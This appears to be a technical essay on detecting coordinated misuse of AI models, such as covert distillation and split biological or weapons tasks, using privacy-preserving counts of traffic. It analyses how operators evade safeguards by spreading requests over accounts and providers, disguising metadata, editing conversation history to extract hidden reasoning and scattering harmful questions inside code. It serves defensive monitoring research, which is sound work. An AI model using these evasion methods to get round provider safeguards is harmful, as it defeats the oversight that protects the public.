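# Detecting coordinated misuse of AI models with privacy-preserving summaries of traffic

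## Misuse that shows only across many accounts

Providers of large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, answer requests from millions of people and programs. They try to catch people who want help with fraud, hacking or weapons, usually by checking one request or one conversation at a time. This misses coordinated misuse, because an operator spreads a campaign (a set of requests that serve a single purpose) over many accounts. Each request looks ordinary, and the purpose is visible only to someone who looks at the accounts together.

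Examining many accounts together normally means storing what users write. Many customers object to that, and some insist on zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after handling a request. One possible solution is to keep small running tallies of the traffic, add random noise so that they reveal little about any one person, and delete the text. Network engineers have long used tallies like these to monitor internet traffic. How much a provider could learn from them about a campaign against an AI model depends on how the operator coordinates it.

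### One conversation at a time

Requests reach a provider through a chat app or an API, which lets a customer's own software send prompts to the model. The model is trained to refuse some requests. The provider also runs classifiers, usually smaller models that read an exchange and score it for one kind of danger, such as biological weapons. When the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer, and staff may then review the account and close it.

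Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a case that a classifier detected from the text of a request alone. In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways relevant to how it spreads and escapes the immune system. The application also placed the work at a military research institute. Staff investigated and banned the accounts behind the request.

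Other cases in the same report contained much less evidence for a classifier to detect. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, Anthropic's model, played the human matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was not visible in any single chat. A buyer in Russia sourcing goods with military uses sent Claude requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier look-ups that, in Anthropic's words, "seem individually mundane". A stricter classifier would not have helped much here, because one strict enough to block a request for a price quote would also block ordinary purchasing departments.

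### Three patterns of coordination

The easiest pattern to picture is many accounts sending near-identical requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to back its insights with complete reasoning. Any consultancy might send that prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The repetition is the evidence, so a defender who can recognise different wordings of the same request can detect this pattern by counting them.

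An operator can also split one task across accounts, using one to request navigation code, another a test routine and another a parts list. Counting repeated requests won't detect this, because the requests are all different. The defender needs linkage, which is evidence that two accounts belong to the same operator, or some idea of how the pieces fit together, and for some tasks even that may not be enough. The nearest documented case is a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic reports that its members split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed what they were building, but does not describe a split across accounts.

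A third pattern is distillation, the bulk collection of one model's answers to train another. Providers routinely and legitimately use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller, cheaper "student" this way, but it is misuse when a competitor does it covertly to someone else's model. The harm comes from the exchanges taken together, since any one of them may be a coding question that anybody could ask. The questions need not resemble each other, because a developer collecting practice tasks for a new model wants them varied. The volume of prompts, the narrow range of skills they cover and their regular structure reveal the distillation.

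In practice, harvesting and repetition overlap. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba attached the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer. Detecting such a campaign depends heavily on what a defender chooses to count. Counting instructions would have revealed this one at once, while counting the underlying questions might have shown only a broad mix of software problems.

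### What providers have documented

Most publicly reported cases involve distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

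By September Anthropic had counted larger numbers of exchanges, over 151 million by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026 and over 23 million by Moonshot. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Other providers have reported campaigns too. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions one that sent over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini.

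OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July 2026. The operators found a way to make the model reproduce, in readable form, the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but left open whether all the activity was connected.

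Dividing the published totals gives a rough idea of how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million in a day | about 860 | Anthropic |
| Zhipu, June 2026 | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | about 280 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi, March and April 2026 | over 1,500 | over 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 | Anthropic |
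| Moonshot, passing its own customers' requests to Claude | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in ten days | about 6 | Anthropic |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July 2026 | 4,000 | 16,000 in two days | 2 | Johnson |

These are averages, and some accounts surely sent far more requests than others. A limit on requests per account might catch Alibaba at its peak, though a busy programmer's coding agent can also send hundreds of requests a day. No limit that ordinary customers would tolerate would catch an account that sends only two a day.

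Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives this reduction in reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes out its working. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, so the totals from before and after the change both omit any distiller it never noticed.

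It is also doubtful how much of the cut came from looking across accounts. The Chinese financial journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of defence. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, a common trick for drawing out the model's reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning and wrongly stops fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless cases. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and customers now pay for requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Most of this acts on single requests or single accounts, and it works because distillers value the reasoning most. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a standard coding test, against 71.8 percent for one trained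 on summaries. A provider can therefore make its output less useful to distillers by showing only summaries of the reasoning, but this does not help against a fraudster who wants ordinary answers.

Campaigns also spread their traffic across several companies. In a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six named companies of deliberately distributing requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that no single company sees enough to raise an alarm. When one route closes, software automatically switches the traffic to another. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September, calling them groundless in fact and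 law and describing distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

### The biological cases

Distillation mainly hurts a provider's business and affects safety indirectly. There is much less documented evidence of coordination to get help with biological weapons, which is probably the misuse that providers fear most. Anthropic believes its September report was the first from any company to publish cases of possible biological misuse. The report describes five cases and does not assert that the scientists involved meant harm.

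The chikungunya application is the only one of the five that involved many accounts. It came from a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell. The platform sent their prompts through a zero-retention service, which hid the content, while its developers worked through resellers and accounts with invented identities. The developers also wrote software that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The accounts were interchangeable ways to reach the model, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that anyone split one piece of research among them.

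In the case involving orthopoxviruses (the virus family that includes smallpox), more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared a single account, the reverse of splitting one task across several accounts. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. In the remaining cases, individual researchers worked on avian influenza, venoms and toxins. The avian influenza work took several weeks and thousands of messages.

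Anthropic has published no case of a biological task split across accounts. Perhaps nobody has needed to try, since the classifier did little to hinder the venom and toxin work, which could just as well have had a medical purpose. Or perhaps people have tried and succeeded. The five cases can't show which explanation is right, because they include only misuse that the provider found. They do show that counting accounts is a poor way to count people, since one operator may hold thousands of accounts and a dozen customers may be behind a single account.

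### What the companies tell about detection

Anthropic has published the clues it uses to detect coordinated misuse, but not how it weighs them. For the February campaigns, it lists matching IP addresses (the network addresses requests come from), details attached to the requests, shared payment methods, identical patterns of use, synchronised timing and tips from other companies. It has also built tools to spot coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. In September it added that it tries to trace a suspicious network to a particular organisation before acting, so that it can remove the whole network at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and volumes that only a large enterprise would normally produce.

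Anthropic does not disclose, in either of its two descriptions of these campaigns, how many accounts must share a payment card before anyone looks, how alike two prompts must be, or how often its tools link innocent customers. The error rate below 0.1 percent is for the classifier that blocks extraction, not the tools that link accounts. OpenAI has disclosed even less. Johnson found no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot, and the company declined to add any "for security reasons". There is a fair case for withholding these details, because an operator who knows a threshold can stay just under it, but outsiders then cannot check how well cross-account detection works.

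Most of the published clues concern metadata, the facts about a request other than its words, which a provider could keep even if it deleted every prompt. Operators know this and try to hide their metadata. Alibaba's accounts used home internet connections as relays, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and NSA, CISA and FBI note that some resellers disguise user metadata automatically. Once an operator has disguised the metadata, the main clue left is the content of the requests.

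### Counting without keeping the text

Anthropic's own findings show why someone would want that text deleted. Several of the Chinese companies had passed their customers' conversations on to Claude, and in them Anthropic found names, email addresses, company data, working credentials for a Russian government database and surveillance-camera data on one person in Chengdu. The customers did not know that a second company could read any of it. When a provider stores prompts, a thief may steal them, an employee may read them, or a court may order the provider to hand them over. Deleting the text prevents all three, although Anthropic argues that safe access to its models in biology requires some retention.

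Computer scientists call a long series of records that arrive one after another a stream, and they study what one can learn from it by reading each record once. A sketch is a small table of numbers that a program updates with every record and later uses to answer questions about the whole stream. To sketch a stream of prompts, a program would, roughly, give each prompt a label, called an item, which it shares with other prompts that ask for the same thing. The program would add to the tallies for that item and then delete the prompt, so nobody could go back and read what the user wrote. The table can stay the same size whether a million prompts pass or a billion, but its answers are estimates and cover only the questions that the designers chose in advance.

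Sketches work well for finding heavy hitters, which are items that make up more than a set share of the stream, such as one request in a thousand. A campaign of near-identical requests may become a heavy hitter, but so can a popular homework question or an instruction that one company's software sends all day. It therefore also helps to estimate the distinct count, the number of different accounts that sent an item. Ten thousand copies from a single account probably come from somebody's program, but the same number from 5,000 accounts all opened last week would be worth investigating. Some campaigns are too small to be heavy hitters. For example, 16,000 prompts in two days would be a tiny share of the traffic at a provider the size of OpenAI.

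Counts can still expose individuals. If a table shows that exactly one account in a small firm asked about leaving an abusive husband, deleting the prompt has not protected the woman who wrote it. Differential privacy is a guarantee against this kind of leak. It requires that whatever a program publishes would have been almost as likely if any one person's requests had never been in the data, and programs usually achieve this by adding random noise to the counts. Noise large enough to hide one person barely changes a count of ten thousand but swamps a count of five. This makes differential privacy attractive for detecting campaigns, because a large group of accounts behind one item stands out while each account stays hidden. However, a campaign's operator can evade detection by spreading the requests over enough wordings, sub-tasks and providers that every count is too small to distinguish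 from the noise.

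## Setting the requirements: what to detect, whom to protect, how many false alarms

No monitor can detect every campaign. Before choosing an algorithm, the designer must decide which campaigns the monitor must detect, how much anyone may learn from it about ordinary users, and how many harmless cases staff have time to examine. These requirements conflict because the noise that protects users also hides small campaigns, and a monitor sensitive enough to detect them raises more false alarms.

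### The campaign

The designer first has to choose which pattern of misuse to detect, because a table of counts works far better for near-identical requests than for a task split into dissimilar parts. The designer must also define "detected". In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a cross-account monitor, which judges each request in light of requests from other accounts. They wanted it to find rare, disguised requests among many harmless ones, act during the attack, and remember evidence from millions of users without slowing most of them down. They counted a campaign as detected once the monitor refused one of its harmful requests. This definition suits a hacking task in which each step depends on the last, but it is weak for distillation, where the operator loses one answer and carries on.

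Suppose a provider receives one billion prompts a day from 100 million accounts, and a campaign uses 500 of those accounts to send 20 prompts each per day. That is 10,000 prompts a day, or one in every 100,000. The average account sends ten prompts a day, so an account that sends 20 would not seem unusual.

Some real campaigns have been much larger. In June 2026 Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, 64 times as many as in the invented campaign, although each account averaged only about 26 a day. A monitor barely sensitive enough to detect the Alibaba campaign would miss the invented one.

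How quickly a monitor must raise an alarm depends on the harm. In distillation, the damage grows with every answer, so even a late alarm prevents some of it. But operators replace banned accounts quickly, in one case within hours, according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy. A monitor that reports once a day would give the operator time to collect 10,000 answers and open new accounts.

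With hacking, an alarm can come too late to prevent anything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls within a "harm window", which opens when the AI agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one 72-message test conversation, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 would be useless. In conversations where the user had split up a harmful task, the median window was ten messages, which software can send in minutes. A campaign across many accounts may take longer, but a daily count is too slow if the last few requests do the damage.

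### The people who might read the data

Staff, intruders and courts can access a monitor's data as well as stored prompts, and the staff who run the monitor could change the program to save the text. Readers of published statistics, including other companies with whom the provider shares its findings, see only the results.

The legal demands come in several forms. Anthropic's reporting on government requests says that a US agency can ask it to preserve data for 90 days, though that request alone doesn't oblige the company to disclose anything. National Security Letters can demand limited information about a user's identity. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can request the content of conversations and other records. A provider that has deleted a prompt may still hold the prompt's hash and risk score, as well as the table of counts.

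This is why a provider can keep the promise "we do not keep the text" and still break the promise "nobody can learn what you asked." The second promise covers whatever anyone could work out from everything that remains, and it is much harder to keep.

A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But an employer who suspects that someone asked how to report the firm for fraud can hash that question and look for a match. *Count-Min*, a common sketch for counting items, also uses hashes, and *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation* (2021) points out that Count-Min does not protect users from anyone who has its hash functions. The system has to keep those functions to work. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop an outsider who lacks the key, but not an employee or a court with access to it.

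Embeddings make it easier to guess what a customer asked. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a guess doesn't have to match the question word for word. A risk score contains much less detail, but "0.93 for biological weapons" beside a customer's name is an accusation, and once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the customer was, for example, a nursing student. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built would violate even the weaker promise, because it keeps suspicious conversations along with their scores.

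Differential privacy may cover only what the provider publishes. A stricter version called pan-privacy also covers the program's memory. *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (2019) defines it as requiring both the final answer and the internal state (everything the program holds between one item and the next) to satisfy differential privacy. An intruder who copied the table once would then learn very little about any one user's data. The definition assumes that nobody looks at the memory after an item arrives and before the table is updated. This gap matters at an AI provider because the model has to hold the prompt in memory while it writes an answer.

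*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) distinguishes announced intrusions, such as a subpoena, from unannounced ones, such as hacking. After a subpoena, the provider can add fresh noise to the table and continue. It can't do this after a hack it doesn't notice, so an intruder who returns can compare two copies of the table and see what changed. The privacy guarantee therefore covers only one unannounced intrusion.

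### One prompt, one account or one person

Designers also have to choose what unit the privacy guarantee protects. *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* protects each element of the stream, which here would be one prompt. If someone sends 20 prompts about the same illness, that guarantee hides each prompt but may not hide the illness. *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation* protects the user instead, so the noise has to hide everything that one user contributed. Designers can reduce the noise needed by limiting how much each account adds to a count, for instance by counting an account only once per item per day. They also have to choose what period the guarantee covers, since one that covers a day of an account's prompts is much weaker over a year.

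Protecting an account can mean protecting a whole team, because some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, according to NSA, CISA and FBI. A person with separate work and private accounts gets less protection than the guarantee suggests, because the guarantee hides each account but not necessarily the two together.

The most practical unit to protect is the account, rather than the person with all their accounts. The operator of the invented campaign may be one person with 500 accounts, and a guarantee that hid everything one person does would hide the campaign too. Protecting each account separately gives someone with hundreds of accounts a weaker guarantee than someone with one or two, and cross-account detection works only because of that difference.

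### The false-alarm budget

Suppose the invented provider runs a classifier on every prompt, and it catches 99 percent of the campaign's prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. These rates are optimistic for a campaign whose prompts look ordinary. The classifier would flag 9,900 of the campaign's 10,000 prompts and about ten million of the other 999,990,000, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. If each alarm took one minute to review, the provider would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

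*Agentic Security* (2026), on AI systems that test computer networks by attacking them, gives the general formula. Let Ω be the odds that a prompt belongs to the campaign before any check, here about 1 to 100,000. Let Λ be the classifier's detection rate divided by its false positive rate, here 99. The share of alarms that are correct is then

ΩΛ / (1 + ΩΛ).

For half the alarms to be correct, Λ would have to be about 100,000. Even a classifier that caught every campaign prompt could wrongly flag at most one harmless prompt in 100,000.

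Published error rates for classifiers depend on the traffic used to test them. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that their classifier, which reads a model's internal activity, caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations. They chose harmless conversations that were difficult to classify, so the share flagged in ordinary harmless traffic is probably much lower. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured real traffic. In December 2025 their system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05 percent of queries to one of Anthropic's models. At that rate, the invented provider would flag 500,000 prompts a day.

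Test sets can also make a monitor look much more precise than it would be in use. In one part of the benchmark from Pramod and colleagues, 582 of 1,165 conversations are harmful, so most alarms from even a mediocre monitor would be correct. They therefore recommend first deciding how many harmless cases staff can review, then choosing the monitor that detects the most misuse without exceeding that number. Their own limit, a false alarm rate of 10 percent, is suitable for comparing monitors, but it would allow 100 million false alarms a day at the invented provider.

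A low false alarm rate per prompt can still mean a high rate per customer. If 1 percent of harmless prompts were flagged at random, a customer who sends ten a day would have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm each day, and about a 95 percent chance over a month. Real errors probably cluster on people such as nurses and security engineers, so most customers would see fewer false alarms and those groups would see more. A monitor that judges items instead of prompts makes far fewer decisions. If it checked a million items a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, staff would have ten false alarms a day to review. But each could involve thousands of innocent accounts if the item were, for example, a popular homework question.

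The right budget for false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The system sent those queries to a less capable model, so most users still got an answer. In August 2026 the company announced an update that reduced these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", which it can widen to miss fewer dangerous requests.

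Banning someone is more serious. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. The invented classifier would raise nearly seven times that many false alarms in a day. The report also counts 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful ones, but these figures don't give an error rate, since the number of appeals was under 4 percent of the number of bans and some innocent users surely left without appealing.

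### What a first filter buys

Providers already use a lightweight filter to decide which exchanges need a check that takes more compute. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. It could flag generously because a flag led only to a second check, not a refusal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a lightweight classifier to settle the clear cases and sent the rest, fewer than 10 percent, to a full language model. The main aim of both designs was to save compute.

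A filter can also make the campaign a larger share of the traffic that a cross-account monitor examines. Suppose a first filter keeps 0.1 percent of the invented provider's traffic, or one million prompts a day. The benefit depends on how many of the campaign's 10,000 prompts pass the filter.

| Campaign prompts that pass the filter | Number kept | Share of the million kept |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9,000 | about 1 in 110 |
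| 5 percent | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 percent, the same as overall traffic | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the best case, the classifier from before would now raise 8,910 true alarms and about 9,900 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. Filtering would also help counting. If all 9,000 prompts had the same label, that label would make up 0.9 percent of the filtered stream and would easily be a heavy hitter at a threshold of one in a thousand. In the unfiltered stream, its share would be a hundred times too small to reach that threshold.

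The calculation assumes that the filter and the classifier make independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently worded instructions to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs and amount to "one detector with extra latency". Cunningham and colleagues found that when they combined a classifier that read the model's internal activity with one that read the text, the errors were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers.

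A filter also protects privacy by keeping 99.9 percent of prompts out of the tables. But being in the tables then reveals more about a user, because everyone there has sent something that looked suspicious.

The last row of the table shows the filter's main weakness. When an operator has split a task, a filter that scores each request for harm may detect nothing unusual, and the campaign's prompts pass no more often than anyone else's. The filter then discards 99.9 percent of the evidence, and the campaign's share of the remaining traffic is no higher than before. The same happens with distillation prompts that resemble ordinary coding questions. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem within single prompts, where attackers got past an earlier filter by scattering pieces of a harmful question through a block of code. They responded by checking the model's answer together with the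 prompt, since the model often reassembled the pieces in its reply. An operator who spreads the pieces across accounts can assemble them elsewhere, so no single answer need contain the whole.

Filtering by topic instead of apparent harm would help in some cases. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a first stage that checks whether content relates to biology. Such a filter would keep harmless-looking pieces of a biological task, but it would also keep a lot of biology homework, so it would almost certainly keep more than 0.1 percent of traffic. It would still miss pieces that belong to other subjects, such as a request for shipping prices.

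### Numbers to fix

Before choosing an algorithm, the designer should be able to fill in the following:

- Daily traffic in prompts and accounts: one billion and 100 million in the example.
- The smallest campaign that the monitor must detect (500 accounts with 20 prompts each), and how many different wordings the operator may use.
- The required chance of detecting a campaign of that size, and how many of its accounts the alarm must help to find.
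- The longest acceptable delay between the first prompt and the alarm.
- How long the provider keeps text, hashes, embeddings, scores and counts, and who can read each of them.
- The unit of privacy, the period it covers, and the most that one unit may add to any count.
- How many unannounced intrusions the guarantee must withstand.
- The number of false alarms that staff can review in a day, and how many harmless accounts each may involve.
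- The share of traffic that the first filter keeps, and the smallest share of a campaign's prompts that must pass it for the monitor to work.

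## Turning prompts into items that can be counted

The designer has to decide which prompts to count as the same, because a sketch adds two prompts to the same tally only if they get the same label. Labels that are too narrow spread a campaign over thousands of tallies of one, and labels that are too broad hide it among harmless prompts. No later step can correct a bad choice, because the program has already deleted the text.

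Comparing every prompt with every other would remove the need for labels but take far too long. Leskovec (2025) calculates in a Stanford lecture that one million documents make about 500 billion pairs, which take five days to compare at a million comparisons a second. At that speed, comparing one day's prompts at the invented provider would take about 16,000 years.

### Exact hashes

The narrowest label is a hash of the whole prompt. The program first normalises the text, for example by changing it to lower case and removing punctuation. Prompts that are identical after normalisation get the same label, and if the hash is long enough, different ones practically never do.

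Normalising prompts too much merges ones that should stay separate. A program that deletes numbers so that "question 14" matches "question 15" also merges a request about 5 milligrams of a drug with one about 500. But the main weakness of exact hashes is that they separate prompts that should be counted together. Changing one word produces an unrelated label, so if an operator's software adds a random word to each of 10,000 prompts, the result is 10,000 labels with a count of one each.

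The designer can limit this by hashing each sentence separately, which would have put the instruction that Alibaba attached to its requests under a single label. It would also produce a large count for any honest company whose software starts every prompt with the same text.

### MinHash and SimHash

Similarity hashes tolerate more variation in wording, because they tend to give similar texts the same label. MinHash, one such hash, had been the usual tool for finding near-duplicate texts for more than two decades, according to *RETSim* (2023), which proposes a neural network for the same task. In scientific publishing, *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022) used MinHash to link referee accounts that had submitted similar comments. AI providers face a similar problem, since one referee's comments may look ordinary until they are compared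 with another's.

MinHash cuts a text into short overlapping pieces called shingles, such as every pair of neighbouring words. It hashes each shingle and keeps the smallest hash. *Finding Similar Items II* (Schönhuth, 2023) explains that two texts have the same smallest hash with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity, *s*. This is the number of shingles the texts share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together.

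The program repeats this with many hash functions, divides the results into *b* bands of *r* rows (values) each, and makes one label from each band. All the values in a band agree with probability s^r, so two texts share at least one label with probability

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Longer bands reduce accidental matches, and more bands reduce missed ones.

SimHash assigns each shingle a random list of positive and negative numbers. It adds up the lists for all the shingles in a text and keeps only the sign of each total, as one bit. If θ is the angle between the vectors that represent two texts, each bit agrees with probability

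1 − θ/π.

Identical texts have an angle of zero between them and agree on every bit. Texts with no shingles in common are at right angles and agree on about half their bits, as they would by chance.

Suppose a campaign's original prompt is "Act as an expert data analyst and explain your reasoning before you answer." A light paraphrase changes "explain" to "show". A heavier one is "You are a senior data analyst, so show your working before you answer." Each text contains 12 word pairs. The light paraphrase shares ten of them with the original, out of 14 different pairs across the two texts, so s is 10/14, or about 0.71. With 20 bands of five rows, the chance of a shared label is 1 − (1 − 0.71^5)^20, which is about 98 percent. For SimHash, the cosine of the angle is 10/12, which gives an angle of 33.6 degrees and an 81 percent chance that any one bit agrees.

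| Compared with the original prompt | Light paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs shared, out of all different pairs | 10 of 14 | 3 of 21 |
| Same exact hash | no | no |
| Chance of sharing at least one of 20 MinHash labels | 98 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Chance of sharing any particular MinHash label | 19 percent | 0.006 percent |
| Average number of SimHash bits that differ, out of 64 | 12 | 27 |

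The 98 percent is less useful than it looks, because a sketch needs many prompts under the same label. If all 10,000 prompts in the invented campaign were light paraphrases like this one, each of the original's 20 labels would collect only about 1,900 of them on average. Bands of two rows would raise that to about 5,100 but would also put many more unrelated prompts under the same label. Since each prompt now adds to 20 tallies, the designer must also add more noise to hide each one.

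SimHash does worse here. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007) found in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* that 64-bit fingerprints suited a collection of eight billion web pages, but near-duplicate pages typically differ only in details such as advertisements and timestamps. Changing one word in a 13-word prompt matters much more, and the chance that all 64 bits still agree is about two in a million. Using only the first 16 bits as the label would group about 370 of the campaign's 10,000 prompts, but with some 15,000 unrelated ones, because a billion prompts would share only 65,536 possible labels.

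Both methods compare wording, so they readily merge "How do I report a phishing email to my bank?" with "How do I write a phishing email to my bank?" They also treat a request and its translation as different items.

### Embedding clusters

An embedding represents a prompt's meaning, so the embedding of a heavily paraphrased prompt should stay close to that of the original. To turn embeddings into labels, the program chooses a set of central points from past traffic and gives each new prompt the number of the nearest point. It can instead form clusters as prompts arrive.

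The monitor's ability to detect a campaign depends on the number of clusters. With 10,000 clusters, the hypothetical provider would count an average of 100,000 prompts a day in each. A campaign of 10,000 prompts a day that fell entirely into an average cluster would raise its count by 10 percent, but a news story could cause the same increase. With a million clusters, the average would be 1,000 prompts a day, and the same campaign would raise the count to eleven times that. But when clusters are smaller, paraphrases of the same prompt are more likely to be assigned to different clusters.

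Clusters group together everyone who asks about the same thing, whatever their reasons, and split up a distillation campaign whose questions cover many subjects. The operator of a campaign can move a prompt to another cluster by surrounding the request with a long, irrelevant story. The provider can also move prompts by accident when it updates the embedding model, after which the new labels no longer correspond to the old counts.

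### BinaryShield

Microsoft must keep the logs of several of its AI services separate for legal and internal reasons, so an attack that one service detects may go unnoticed in another for months. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) proposes a way for such services to compare attacks without sharing prompts. It focuses on prompt injection, in which malicious instructions in a text manipulate a model, and includes attempts to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

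When a service flags a prompt, a program inside that service replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. It computes an embedding of the redacted text and keeps only the sign of each number, which gives 768 bits with one of the embedding models they tested. Then it applies randomised response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, where a random element lets people deny their answers. The program keeps each bit with probability

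p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. At α = 2, the setting in most of the tests, it keeps 88 percent of the bits and flips about 92 of the 768.

The service sends this fingerprint to the other services, along with facts such as the region and the tools the model used. The other services have fingerprinted their own logs in the same way. They count the fingerprints that differ from this one by no more than a set number of bits, and report only the count.

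No public dataset shows the same attack at several services, so Gill and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite known attacks. When it replaced up to ten words with synonyms, BinaryShield and SimHash both matched the rewritten versions almost perfectly. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94 and SimHash had 0.77. F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of true pairs that are found.

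They also hid the attacks among real conversations, in a collection of 100,000 prompts. BinaryShield ranked the right attack first in 79.2 percent of searches and in the top five in 92.9 percent. Full embeddings without noise reached 85.3 and 96.5 percent, so even an unprotected embedding fairly often fails to match a paraphrased attack. On WildJailbreak, another collection of attacks, BinaryShield ranked the right one first in 93.8 percent of searches. Searching for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds with BinaryShield and 14.5 seconds with full embeddings. Lowering α adds more noise, which quickly made the system useless. Among 50,000 prompts, BinaryShield ranked the right attack first in 44 percent of searches at α = 1 and in none at α = 0.1.

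The F1 score comes from a test with equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs. The underlying figures imply that about 8 percent of the unrelated pairs counted as matches. At the same threshold, a search through a million unrelated prompts would return about 80,000 of them. A stricter threshold would return fewer unrelated prompts but miss more paraphrases.

BinaryShield's fingerprints also cannot serve as labels in a sketch. BinaryShield adds noise to each fingerprint separately, so two fingerprints of the same prompt differ in about 160 bits on average and almost never match exactly. Someone therefore has to keep all the fingerprints and search them for near matches.

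With α = 2, the formal privacy guarantee is much weaker than it appears. Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal by setting a number called epsilon. Changing the protected record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^epsilon. Here α is the epsilon for a single bit. The factors multiply across all the bits in which two prompts' fingerprints differ, so the epsilon for a whole prompt can reach 2 × 768, or 1,536. Designers usually aim for single digits, and a guarantee with an epsilon above a thousand is practically worthless. Repeated prompts weaken the protection further. If a user sent the same prompt nine times, a majority vote over the nine fingerprints would restore all but one or two of the original bits.

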